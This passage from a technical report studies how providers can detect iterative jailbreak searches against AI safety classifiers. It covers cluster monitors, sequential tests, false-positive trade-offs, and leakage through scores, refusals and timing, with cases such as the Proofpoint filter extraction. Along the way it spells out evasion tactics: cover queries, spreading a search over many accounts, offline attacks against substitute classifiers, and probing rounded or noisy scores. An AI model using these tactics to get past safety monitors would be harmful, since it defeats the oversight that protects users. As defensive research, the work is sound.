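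### A test against iterative jailbreaking

In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested a version of this monitor against automated searches. Their paper, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, is apparently the first to study stateful classifiers as a defence against iterative jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps adjusting a prompt until it gets through.

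In their version, a language model acts as the classifier and either allows or blocks each prompt. Every prompt also joins the cluster whose centroid is most similar to it, provided that the similarity is at least 0.6. The measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. A prompt that doesn't reach 0.6 with any centroid starts a new cluster.

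When a cluster has five prompts, a second language model reads a sample of them, starting with any that the classifier blocked, then the most recent. If the model judges the cluster harmful, the system refuses every later prompt that falls into it.

The researchers ran two published search methods on 35 forbidden requests. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, from UK AISI, could use up to 250,000 queries per request, and PAIR, an older method, could use up to 9,600. The only feedback either method received was whether the system had blocked each query. Against the classifier alone, Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded on 77% of the requests and PAIR on 80%. With the cluster monitor, the success rates fell to 0% and 9%, respectively.

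The searches failed because their queries were so similar that they fell into a few clusters. Once the system had blocked those clusters, it refused every query, so its answers carried 0 bits of information and could not guide the search. The monitor could disrupt a search this way without identifying the attacker or linking any accounts. With only 35 requests, however, the observed success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

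Sabolić and colleagues also measured how often this protection blocked honest users' prompts. They took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations, used 20,000 of them to fill the clusters, and then mixed the attack queries with more honest prompts. The classifier alone blocked 0.35% of the honest prompts, and the full system blocked 3.5%. This increase of 3.15 percentage points is far above the half percentage point that Anthropic's researchers allowed their first Constitutional Classifiers on a similar collection. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the second model might lower the rate.

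Most of this increase comes from merging. A blocked cluster stays blocked, so an honest person who later asks about something similar is refused. An attacker can provoke such blocks deliberately. The success rates and false positive rates come from separate runs, and the success-rate runs contained no honest traffic. In a real system, honest prompts would join some of the attacker's clusters, which might make the attack harder for the second model to recognise.

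Attacks that Sabolić and colleagues adapted to the monitor restored the success rate to as much as 100%.

### What could graded scores add?

This version of the monitor groups prompts by their text and receives only the classifier's verdicts, not the graded scores that the original used. Five allowed requests for cake recipes therefore produce the same verdicts as five allowed requests that scored 0.71, 0.74, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79, and both groups go to the second model once they have five members.

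With graded scores, the provider could skip reviewing low-scoring clusters, such as those about recipes. The second model may block an honest cluster by mistake whenever it reviews one, so reviewing fewer harmless clusters might lower the 3.5% false-block rate. Nobody appears to have tested this on iterative jailbreaking. The benefit may be small if most false blocks come from clusters about borderline subjects, because those clusters probably have high scores too and the provider would still review them.

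A defender can easily overestimate how unusual a cluster of near-threshold scores is, because the requests in a cluster share a subject, and honest requests on some subjects often score near the threshold. If honest requests fell in the near-threshold band independently, each with a probability of 0.8%, all five requests in a group would fall in the band about once in 30 billion times. But if half of all honest questions about a particular poison fall in the band, the probability for a group of five is about 3%. A provider would have to measure how often honest requests on each subject fall in the band, and would have little data for rare subjects.

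Graded scores would probably help most against attackers who avoid refusals. On the commercial image detector described earlier, an attack modified to avoid refusals drew fewer than half as many as the original and had more than four times as many queries allowed. If an attacker achieved a similar result with prompts, a monitor that received only verdicts would have fewer blocked examples to pass to the second model, but the allowed queries could still score close to the threshold.

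The order of the scores is harder to use because a cluster contains requests from several people, so the scores from one search are no longer consecutive. The provider could instead link each request to the most similar earlier one and test the scores along that chain, but this too is untested, and honest users who reword their requests could still cause false alarms.

Classifier scores can't correct a wrong grouping of queries. Sun and colleagues prove a strict version of this for divided tasks. They compare two situations in which the service receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order. In one, a single person collects all the answers, and in the other, the accounts belong to unrelated people. Classifier scores, embeddings and summaries are calculated from the requests, so they are identical in both situations and a defender can't use them to tell which one is real.

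Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences on 91 divided tasks, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces of work and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten, including one that knew exactly what each request would contribute to a harmful task, either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. They conclude that a provider must either have evidence from outside the requests, such as a reliable way to link identities, or make new identities expensive.

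An adversarial search should be easier to detect than a task divided into separate requests. The queries in a search are variants of a forbidden one, so they tend to be similar unless the attacker works to disguise them. The pieces of a divided task may not resemble one another, and each may be an ordinary request. A provider can block a cluster of variants without knowing how many people sent them. But it would need to know more than the text and the scores to tell an attacker with two accounts from two people who copied the same prompt from a forum.

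## How early is the warning, and how many honest users does it catch?

Even a provider that can list each user's queries in order has to decide how much evidence to wait for. If it acts on the first few near-threshold scores, it will accuse many honest users, but if it waits until it is certain, the attacker may find a way past the safeguards first.

### Weighing each query as it arrives

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a method for such decisions, the sequential probability ratio test. He developed it for quality control in factories, where inspectors wanted to stop testing a batch as soon as the result was clear. The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which here is

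Λ = (probability of the queries so far, if they come from a search) / (probability of the same queries, if they come from ordinary use)

Let q be the share of ordinary queries that fall in the near-threshold band, and let a be the share of queries in an attacker's search that do. Each query in the band multiplies Λ by a/q, and each query outside it multiplies Λ by (1 − a)/(1 − q).

This example assumes that q is 2%, which is more cautious than the 0.8% used so far for the invented classifier, and that a is 40%, the figure from the ten-query bisection. A query in the band multiplies Λ by 0.40/0.02 = 20, and any other query multiplies it by 0.60/0.98 = 0.612. The provider raises the alarm when Λ reaches one million.

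Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. A search's queries add, on average,

0.40 × ln 20 + 0.60 × ln 0.612 = 1.198 − 0.294 = 0.904

each, and ln 1,000,000 is 13.8. The alarm therefore goes off after about 13.8/0.904, or 15, queries. As a check, 15 queries with six in the band give 20⁶ × 0.612⁹, or about 770,000, just short of the limit. Five queries in the band in a row give 3.2 million, so the alarm can go off as early as the fifth query but never before.

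The limit of one million also controls false alarms. For an ordinary user, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0.612 = 1, so the average value of Λ stays at 1 however many queries the user sends. If more than one ordinary user in a million ever reached the limit, those users alone would push the average above 1. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most one in a million per user, even if the provider checks after every query. The batch test described earlier, by contrast, requires the provider to fix the number of queries in advance.

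Wald's original test also has a lower limit, at which the tester accepts the innocent explanation and stops. A provider can't stop watching an account just because its user has behaved well so far, so the version here uses only the upper limit.

### What cover queries buy the attacker

An attacker can hide a search among cover queries. If a fraction f of an account's queries belongs to the search and the rest look ordinary, the share of its queries in the band is q + f(a − q). When one query in ten belongs to the search, that share is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.38 = 5.8%. A query in the band then multiplies Λ by only 0.058/0.02 = 2.9, and the average gain per query falls from 0.904 to about 0.0245. The table shows the results for three levels of dilution.

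| Search queries in the account | Share in the band | Multiplier, in the band | Multiplier, outside | Total queries before the alarm | Search queries among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 20 | 0.612 | 15 | 15 |
| One in 10 | 5.8% | 2.9 | 0.961 | 560 | 56 |
| One in 100 | 2.38% | 1.19 | 0.996 | 40,000 | 400 |

Dilution hurts the provider twice. It reduces the number of extra queries in the band, and it also makes each query in the band weaker evidence, because more of them come from ordinary use. When f is small, the average gain per query is approximately

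[f(a − q)]² / [2q(1 − q)]

The total number of queries before the alarm is 13.8 divided by this gain, or about 3.75/f². For f = 1/100, the formula gives 37,500, close to the exact figure of 40,000. It is less accurate for f = 1/10, where it gives 375 and the exact figure is 560. Diluting the search ten times further therefore multiplies the total by up to 100, but multiplies the attacker's useful queries by at most ten, the same trade-off as in the batch test.

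Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a similar pattern in a simulation where a fixed share of the scores in a stream came from harmful prompts. CUSUM, the running total described earlier, needed about 88 queries to detect a share of 12% and about 930 to detect 4%. Cutting the share to a third therefore made the wait 10.6 times as long, compared with the nine times predicted by a square law. Leong drew the harmful scores from an idealised curve and allowed false alarms in about 6% of honest streams. A provider that tolerated fewer false alarms would have to wait longer.

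The figures in the table assume that the provider has set up the test for the attacker's actual level of dilution. In a test set up for an undisguised search, Λ rises on average only for users with more than about 14% of their queries in the band. An attacker can stay below 14% by sending slightly more than two cover queries for each search query. The provider can instead run a separate test for each of the three levels of dilution and raise the alarm when the average of the three ratios reaches one million. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, and the wait grows by at most about 8%, because a single ratio of three million is enough to raise the alarm.

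### Honest users are not alike

The guarantee applies to users who have 2% of their queries in the band. A biosecurity researcher might have 30% in the band. Each of the researcher's queries would then add an average of 0.30 × ln 20 + 0.70 × ln 0.612, or 0.555, to the test for an undisguised search, so the alarm would go off after about 25 queries, compared with 15 for the attacker.

Suppose the provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to attackers. If all the other users were ordinary, the test would catch the attackers and raise at most ten false alarms, so about 91% or more of the alarms would be correct. Now suppose that 10,000 of the honest users, or about one user in a thousand, are biosecurity researchers like the one above, and that they all send enough queries to set off the alarm. The provider would get about 10,110 alarms, and only about 1% would be correct, because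 the researchers outnumber the attackers by 100 to one.

A stricter limit doesn't keep the test from flagging researchers. If the provider waited until Λ reached a trillion, it would flag the attackers after about 31 queries and the researchers after about 50. Λ keeps growing for both groups because it measures the evidence that a user isn't ordinary, and neither group is ordinary.

Published results mostly cover refusals, but they confirm that classifiers flag some honest users much more often than others. Kramár and colleagues measured false positives separately for different kinds of harmless prompts. The probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, the rates were 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7%.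 An honest security specialist may therefore be refused 10 to 65 times as often as an ordinary programmer.

Other probes did worse in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026). At thresholds carried over from earlier data, the main probes blocked most of the harmless requests in a test set where these were matched by topic to harmful ones. According to the paper, such test sets don't show how common these requests are in real traffic. Leong found the same problem with creative writing, where a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, scored 62% of harmless prompts as unsafe.

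Sometimes the content itself produces middling scores. *SIRF* (2026) describes a content-moderation system, running in production, that sorts items into black, white and gray, where gray means undecided. The gray items score mostly in the middle of the range. The system's developers found no useful threshold for them and left them to an older model. Someone whose work involves gray material will produce such scores all day without trying to get past the safeguards.

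### The ordinary share keeps moving

To detect more diluted searches, a provider has to know more precisely what share of honest users' queries falls in the band. With the test for one search query in ten, evidence accumulates, on average, against any user with more than about 3.6% of queries in the band. If the true share for honest users is 4% instead of 2%, the average honest user will set off that alarm after about 3,000 queries. With the test for one in 100, evidence starts to accumulate against honest users at a share of 2.2%.

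A small change in ordinary traffic can make a sequential test raise false alarms, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) show in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. One of their monitors counts how often Llama Guard 3, an open guard model, gives a low-confidence score, one close to its threshold on either side. The monitor was designed to detect changes in traffic as a whole, but it accumulates evidence in a way that resembles the method above. In the sample used to set it up, 6.1% of scores had low confidence. In later traffic, to which the researchers had added no attacks, the share was 7.3%, and the monitor raised a false alarm in 90 of 90 runs. All the runs reshuffled the same traffic, so the 90 alarms amount to one failure. A stricter setting, based on replays of recorded traffic, reduced the false alarms to 8 of 90 runs.

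Leong's experiment with mixed traffic had a similar result. A monitor that compared recent scores with a stored sample raised false alarms in 4.3% of streams when all the honest prompts came from one source. The rate rose to 23.4% when they came from five kinds of source, including code and creative writing. Leong had already removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, so differences among the allowed prompts were enough to cause alarms. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. For CUSUM, the false alarm rate went to 100% in one run and barely changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

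The way people use a model also changes the classifier's scores. Kramár and colleagues took harmless coding requests and surrounded them with other code, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe design wrongly flagged about 1% of the short prompts and 82% of the long ones. With the design the researchers selected, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. A provider using the first design would have to reset its near-threshold band if it began accepting longer prompts.

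A new classifier can have an even larger effect. *Escalate or Close* (2026) compares classifiers that look for attacks in web traffic. One rule passes a request on for further examination when its score falls between the limit for harmless requests and the limit for attacks. Depending on the classifier, this rule passed on or reported between 0.9% and 32.6% of harmless requests. If a provider switched from a classifier at the low end of that range to one at the high end without remeasuring q, its average customer would look like the biosecurity researcher.

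### Comparing like with like

The obvious remedy is to compare users with others who ask about the same things. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare AI answers to scientific questions, checks for anomalous users this way. For each new rating, it calculates the share of earlier ratings for the same action that were at least as high, then combines these shares across all of the user's ratings.

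A provider could do the same with scores. Suppose a request about toxicology scores 0.72, and 40 of the last 99 toxicology requests scored at least as high. Counting the new request, the share is 41 in 100, which is unremarkable. If a request about cooking scores 0.72 and none of the last 99 cooking requests scored that high, the share is 1 in 100. The method adds −2 ln(share) to the user's total, which is 1.8 for the toxicology request and 9.2 for the cooking request. An honest user's total grows by about 2 per request on average.

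Using a separate baseline for each field protects researchers, but it also protects attackers who search in the same field. If the baseline for biosecurity is 30% and a search still puts 40% of its queries in the band, the average gain per query drops to 0.0226, and the test needs about 610 queries instead of 15. Attackers looking for biological weapons information will be compared with biosecurity researchers. The remedy therefore helps honest users most in the fields where a late alarm is most dangerous.

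A baseline for each user avoids averaging over a whole field, but most users send too few queries for a reliable estimate. If 2% of a user's queries fall in the band over the long run, a sample of 50 would contain one on average, but could easily contain none or three. New accounts have no history. An attacker could also ask borderline questions for a few weeks first, raising their baseline so that the search wouldn't stand out.

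Change detection looks for a sudden rise in a user's near-threshold share, whatever the share was before. It also catches searches that begin after a long run of ordinary queries sooner than the basic test does. After 100 ordinary queries, two of them in the band, Λ in the basic test has fallen to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so a search that began then would need about 62 queries to set off the alarm instead of 15. CUSUM, a change-detection method, prevents this by never letting the ratio fall below 1. Since every query can then be the start of an apparent search, the limit on false alarms is weaker, at one in a million per query instead of per user. If all 10 million users sent 100 queries each, the provider might get up to 1,000 false alarms, compared with ten for the basic test. Honest users can also cause false alarms when their work changes, for example when a chemist starts a new project.

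A baseline that updates itself can come to treat attacks as normal traffic. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of simulated campaigns, adding each campaign to the reference traffic after they had dealt with it. Two of the series ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. In one of these, earlier campaigns made up more than half of the reference traffic by then.

Combining scores with similarity looks more promising, because a biosecurity researcher's borderline questions are usually about different things, while an attacker's are variants of one request. If a similarity check cleared 95% of the researchers and none of the attackers, the provider would be left with 100 correct alarms and about 510 false ones. About one alarm in six would then be right, up from one in 100. To make half of them right, the check would have to clear about 99% of the researchers. The check would probably fail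 most often for people who reword a question after a refusal, since their queries are both borderline and similar. For the same reason, the provider can't treat scores and similarity as independent evidence and multiply them together.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) offers a useful model for testing such combinations. It describes a detector for users who try to copy a language model through its answers. The detector raises an alarm only when three signals occur together. The paper reports false alarms per session for several kinds of simulated heavy honest user, including a researcher who sends long technical queries. None set off the alarm in sessions of 50 queries. The closest were users preparing for an exam with rapid questions about definitions. The 95th percentile of their suspicion scores was 0.57, just below the alarm level of 0.60. One part of the score grows with the number of queries,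 so this margin might disappear for someone who sends several hundred.

### Which comes first, the alarm or the success?

A long automated search can set off an alarm well before it finishes. Nobody has published how many of the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers scored near the threshold, but if the share was 40%, a single account would have set off the alarm almost at once. Spreading the search over 20,000 accounts, at 33 queries each, wouldn't be enough to hide it. If the provider closed each account at the alarm, after about 15 queries, the attacker would get about 300,000 queries, less than half of what the search needed. But if the attacker used 66,000 accounts and sent ten queries from each, about four in five accounts would avoid the alarm.

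Cover queries would be a much less efficient way to hide such a search. Suppose the provider knows only that the ordinary share is between 2.0% and 2.1%. An account in which one query in 380 belongs to a search would then look the same as an ordinary account. At that rate, the attacker would have to send about 250 million queries in all.

A short search can finish before the test raises an alarm. The ten-query bisection put four queries in the band, which brings Λ to only about 8,400. The batch test described earlier caught it, but assumed a lower ordinary share and allowed a false alarm in one honest batch in 10,000. In the example of four refusals followed by a success at 0.78, Λ is only 2.8 when the attacker succeeds. The test counts the four refusals as queries outside the band, so each one makes the attacker look more like an honest user.

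A provider should therefore give refusals their own multiplier. The invented classifier refuses about 0.2% of ordinary requests and about half of the queries in a bisection, so each refusal would multiply Λ by 250. Three in a row would set off the alarm before the attacker in the example succeeded. They would also set it off for an honest person who retried a refused request twice and was refused both times.

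The amount of warning that skilled people would give is harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack three early versions of their classifiers, and the testers together found one high-risk vulnerability for every 53,000 to 114,000 queries. These rates include queries from testers who found nothing, so they don't show how many queries a successful tester needed. On one version, the average vulnerability took 33 hours to find. Even at one query every ten minutes, that would be about 200 queries, well over the 15 or so that the test needs if 40% of queries fall in the band. Refusals alone might be enough to set off the same alarm. If 5% of a tester's queries were refused, compared with the ordinary rate of 0.05%, that would take about 76 queries.

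Some people don't need to search, because they word the request well from the start. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests to be more or less explicit while keeping the same intent. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, refused the blunt version of 344 of them but answered a softer one. Four guard models caught about 35% of these softer requests on average at a threshold that flags 1% of honest prompts, and still missed more than a third at a threshold that flags 10%.

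These figures show roughly how much evidence a near-threshold score provides on a language-model safeguard. A band between Karne's two thresholds would contain 9% of honest prompts and less than a third of the softer harmful requests, so a score in the band would multiply Λ by at most about 3.5. A refusal at the stricter threshold would multiply it by 35. These harmful requests are finished attacks, and the failed attempts in a search might score in the band more often. But for a person who already knows how to phrase a harmful request, a near-threshold score is much weaker evidence than the factor of 20 assumed above.

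Many of the harmful requests that a classifier misses score far from the threshold. Sandoval and Topcu trained two small models to recognise unsafe exchanges that Llama Guard 3 had wrongly allowed. On one collection of exchanges, the model that used the guard's internal activations found 70% of them, while the one that used only the guard's score found 22%. The researchers explain that most of the missed exchanges had received confident "safe" scores.

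An attack prepared offline gives the least warning. Leong tested 22 prompts that another program, with full access to the DeBERTa classifier, had altered until the classifier accepted them. The altered prompts scored about 0.01, as low as ordinary harmless ones, except for four that lost the altered part when the test software shortened them. A monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed the prompts in 38 of 40 runs. An attacker who could do this to a deployed safeguard would need only one query, which would score far below the band.

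Attackers usually have no such access to a provider's classifier and have to practise on a substitute, and prompts that fool the substitute may not fool the real classifier. Leong took 50 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa and sent them to Llama Guard 3. None of them fooled it, although some lowered its score, in one case from about 0.99 to 0.81. An attacker whose prompts failed like this would be refused and have to go back to the substitute or start searching the real system, where the provider could see the scores again.

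Leong also used scores to detect finished attacks, by comparing two classifiers. Of 49 altered prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, 37 produced an unusually large disagreement between DeBERTa and Llama Guard 3. When random text of the same length replaced the alterations, only 6 of 49 did. This check needs no history of earlier queries, but it depends on the attacker having prepared against only one of the classifiers. When the attacker could optimise against two closely related classifiers at once, 11 of 20 prompts ended up with safe scores from both, though some had started with a safe score from at least one.

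## How much do scores, refusals and delays tell the attacker?

The more an attacker learns from each answer, the fewer queries they need to find a way past the safeguards, and the fewer scores the provider can collect before they succeed. The provider's choice of what to show users therefore partly determines how much warning it gets.

### Counting bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, describe an attacker who wants to learn an unknown property T, such as whether a certain approach will get a harmful reply. Each query returns a signal Z. This may be only the text of the answer, or it may include the probabilities the model gave to each token, or its visible reasoning. The leakage I is the mutual information between Z and T, or how many bits one answer tells the attacker about T on average. If the attacker accepts a probability ε of failing, the paper gives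 the minimum number of queries as

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

For a 1% chance of failure, log₂(1/ε) is 6.64, so an attacker would need about 660 queries if each reveals 0.01 bits, or about 66 if each reveals 0.1 bits. Cutting the chance of failure tenfold, to 0.1%, increases the number of queries by only half.

The proof assumes that T stays the same throughout the attack, that the randomness in each answer is independent of earlier answers, and that I is the leakage from the most revealing query the attacker could send. In a real search, some queries reveal far more than others, so the average leakage may be well below that maximum.

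However, the formula does not give a true minimum, because an attacker can need fewer queries. Suppose T has two equally likely values and the answer always reveals which is correct. Each answer leaks one bit, so a single query is enough, but the formula gives seven. The formula also overestimates the number needed when the signal is weak. An answer that is right 60% of the time leaks 0.029 bits, for which the formula gives 229 queries. An attacker who repeats the question until one answer leads the other by 12 would be right more than 99% of the time, after about 59 queries on average.

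The mistake is in the numerator. What the attacker has to overcome is the initial uncertainty about T, which doesn't depend on ε. The paper's own version for K equally likely possibilities avoids the problem:

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I

With 1,000 possible positions for the boundary, a 1% chance of failure and one bit per query, this gives nine queries, just under the ten that bisection needs. In both versions, halving the leakage doubles the number of queries, and this is what matters most to a provider.

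### What seven older models leaked

Kaneko and Baldwin tested this relationship on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks were meant to extract a model's hidden instructions, get harmful replies, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. The models came out between July 2024 and April 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the number of queries needed today may be very different.

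Attackers who saw only the answer's text needed about a thousand queries. With token probabilities they needed about a hundred, and with the model's visible reasoning a few dozen. When the researchers plotted queries against estimated leakage on logarithmic scales, the slopes for attacks that learned from earlier answers were between −0.97 and −1.03 for all seven models, close to the −1 that the formula predicts. For attacks that reworded the request without using the answers, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so more leakage did not consistently reduce the number of queries they needed.

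The leakage estimates are less convincing than the query counts. In the jailbreak tests, an attack counted as successful if a moderation service flagged the reply as harmful. The text of the reply therefore already determined the result, so token probabilities could not, strictly speaking, add any information about it. The estimates came from a small language model trained to relate the signals to success, so part of the measured increase in leakage probably reflects how easily that model could use each signal. The query counts don't depend on the estimates, and they show that attackers needed far fewer queries when they saw more.

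None of these experiments included a separate safety classifier. Exposed classifier scores would probably help attackers in a similar way, because they show how close a request is to being allowed, much as token probabilities show how close the main model is to giving a certain answer. The size of the effect could be quite different.

### Which signals reveal most

The table lists eight signals through which a provider may reveal more than it intends, starting with those likely to help an attacker most. Nobody appears to have compared all eight on one system, so the order is a judgement. The second column gives the most information one answer could carry, based on how many different answers the attacker might see.

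| Signal | Upper limit per query | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score, to two decimals | 6.7 bits | Whether a change helped, even if the request is still blocked |
| Point at which a 500-token answer stops | 9 bits | Which passage pushed the score over the threshold |
| One of four severity levels | 2 bits | Large improvements only |
| Refusal that names one of five reasons | 2.6 bits | Which rule the classifier applied |
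| Which of two components blocked | 1.6 bits | Which safeguard the request has already passed |
| Bare block | 1 bit | Which side of the threshold the request is on |
| Response time | 1 bit, usually far less | Whether the request got an extra check |
| Account warning | 1 bit, usually far less | Whether the provider has noticed the search |

The upper limits on how much information each signal can carry don't determine which signal helps the attacker most, because much of that information may be useless to the attacker. An answer could stop at any of 500 tokens, but the attacker mainly wants to know which sentence caused the problem. A change in the score from 0.93 to 0.91 is only a small part of what the score could convey, but it is enough for the attacker to see that the last edit helped.

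Systems like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ score an answer while the model is writing it, so the point where the answer stops can give an attacker information. A provider could reduce this by releasing the text in blocks of 100 tokens, each only after it passes the check. A 500-token answer would then have six possible outcomes instead of 501, and the most an attacker could learn from the stopping point would fall from 9 bits to 2.6. Honest users would wait longer for the text to appear.

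Attackers can learn more from being blocked if they can tell which component blocked them, as a case in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, illustrates. In 2022, researchers at the security company Norton searched a commercial detector's logs and found phishing websites with altered brand logos. The altered logos fooled the component that compares logos, but other components caught the sites. An attacker who saw only the final decision would not have known that the logo comparison had failed.

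Response time can reveal something about requests that the system allows. In the two-stage designs described earlier, an exchange goes to a slower classifier when its first score passes a low threshold. If this causes a noticeable delay, an attacker could search for that threshold without being refused, and the scores from the search might cluster well below the near-threshold band.

The delay would be a noisy signal, though. Suppose the extra check adds 50 milliseconds and response times normally vary with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. The attacker would have to average the response times of about 350 repeats of a request to be 99% sure whether it got the extra check. Kaneko and Baldwin mention response times as a possible leak but did not test them.

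### Some services return scores on purpose

Moderation services routinely reveal their confidence scores because their customers are developers who need them to protect their own products, although Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that any security-critical system would do so. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. Where relevant, it also returns whether the text or the image triggered a category. The service has a rate limit.

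Developers can also request these results together with a generated answer. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide advises them to use the flag for a first decision and the category scores for logging, routing, audits or human review. The online version of the guide also suggests intervening with accounts that submit flagged content.

All this is useful to honest developers. A children's app may want to block anything that scores above 0.30, while a website for crime writers may want to allow scores up to 0.90. If OpenAI hid the scores, both would have to accept OpenAI's threshold, and neither could send near-threshold requests to a human reviewer or count them as an early warning.

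A developer can receive the scores on its server and show its users only a refusal. This hides the scores within the developer's product, but an attacker who guesses which moderation model the product uses can open an OpenAI account and test inputs on the same model directly. The developer would then see only the finished attack. OpenAI would receive all the attacker's test inputs, but they would look much like those of an honest developer testing a filter, who also sends many borderline examples.

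### The Proofpoint case

The best-documented case of leaked scores comes from email security. In 2019, Pearce and Landers, two researchers at Silent Break Security, found that Proofpoint's filter for companies' incoming email wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) includes code that uses these scores to build a copy of the filter's model. They presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference, on September 7 (InfoconDB, *42*, 2019).

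The headers were meant for Proofpoint's customers, so an outsider needed a way to get them back. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter might score the email and pass it on to the customer's mail server. The server would then return a "bounce" message that included the headers and the scores.

According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the results. Of the several scores in the headers, they chose "mlxlogscore", which was generally between 1 and 999 and on which, unlike the scores in this report, higher meant safer. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, then used this copy to learn which words mattered. For example, "asset" and "calculation" were associated with good scores, and "software" and "unsub" with bad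 ones. The researchers used what they learned to write malicious emails that, according to MITRE ATLAS, got good scores from the real filter and passed it.

The US government's vulnerability database listed the problem on March 30, 2020. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) confirms that an attacker could collect scores from the headers, build a copy of the classifier, and use it to write emails that scored better.

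Proofpoint accepted that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected but rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It objected that the copied engine checked only for spam, not viruses or other malware, and that most customers also used a newer engine with a separate model for each recipient, updated in real time. The company also changed its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would become outdated. It also said that "mlxlogscore" was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam.

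The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers chose that score for its correlation with the filter's other scores, including those for spam and phishing. A provider that hides only its final score may still leak most of the same information through an intermediate one. The other objections are stronger. The public records do not show what share of the malicious emails got through, or whether any got past a customer who used both engines.

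A count of near-threshold scores would probably have missed this attack. To train a copy, an attacker needs examples from the whole range of scores, so there was no reason to expect the emails' scores to cluster near the threshold. The researchers then searched for useful words on their own computers. A run of messages to nonexistent addresses might have been a better warning.

Proofpoint advised customers to check that a recipient exists before accepting an email, which stops these bounce messages. It also told them how to remove the scores from the headers, and said this would not make the filter less effective. Customers who did this would lose a way of seeing the scores in their other systems, which was the main reason for including them.

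Even if the scores are hidden, an attacker can train a copy of the classifier on its yes-or-no decisions. Quiring and colleagues explain that the attacker can choose queries about which the copy is least certain. Once the copy is fairly accurate, many of these queries should be close to the real classifier's boundary, so this kind of copying is more likely to leave a trace of near-threshold scores.

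MITRE ATLAS also describes a test in which researchers at the security company Kaspersky trained a copy of one of the company's malware detectors on the detector's decisions. Most of the files they altered to fool the copy also fooled the real detector. However, the researchers had an advantage because the software on users' computers revealed which features of a file the detector examined.

### Rounding the scores

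MITRE ATLAS recommends showing fewer results, using broader categories, adding randomness and making numerical outputs less precise. More than 20 years ago, designers of biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or fingerprints, also had to decide how much detail their outputs should reveal.

A biometric matcher scores how well a new image matches a stored record. An attacker who can see the score can start with an arbitrary image and use the random search described earlier, this time to raise the score until the matcher accepts the image. This is called hill-climbing. The developers of BioAPI, an industry standard for biometric software, therefore recommended reporting only coarsely rounded scores, so that a small improvement would usually leave the reported score unchanged.

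In 2004, the engineer Andy Adler showed that a modified hill-climbing attack could still reconstruct a face image from rounded scores. The attack damages one part of the image until the score is at the edge between two rounded values. A small improvement elsewhere then changes the reported score.

Suppose the invented classifier reports scores rounded to the nearest 0.10. A request that scores 0.93 and a slightly altered version that scores 0.91 both appear as 0.9, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. If the attacker first adds something that raises the original to 0.96, it appears as 1.0. The same change now lowers the score to 0.94, which appears as 0.9, so the attacker can see that it helped.

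Each edge between two rounded scores acts as an extra decision boundary, so rounding forces the attacker to use more queries to find an edge and stay close to it. Both are easier with an image than with a prompt.

Extra boundaries also make it harder for a provider to choose where to look for an attack. If the provider rounds scores to the nearest 0.10, an attacker could search around 0.55, where the classifier allows every query and none falls in the near-threshold band from 0.60 to 0.80. A provider that publishes severity levels would therefore have to look for clusters of scores at the edge of every level.

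### Adding noise

Instead of rounding, a provider can add a random amount to each reported score. This hides small changes in a single answer, but the random amounts tend to cancel when the attacker averages several answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of τ, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of τ/√n.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and a change to a request lowers its true score by 0.02. The attacker can be 99% sure of recognising the improvement after sending each version about 68 times, or 136 queries in all. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of queries needed. It would also make the scores less useful to honest developers, who usually see each request only once.

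Random decisions near the boundary have a similar effect on an attacker who sees only blocks. A bare block normally reveals up to one bit. If the provider gives the wrong answer with probability r, the limit falls to

1 − H(r)

where H is the entropy formula from earlier. At r = 0.3, it is about 0.12 bits. An attacker who repeats a query until one answer leads the other by six will be right more than 99% of the time, after about 15 queries on average. At r = 0.5 the answer reveals nothing about which side of the threshold the request is on, but the attacker can still find the edges of the region in which the answers are random.

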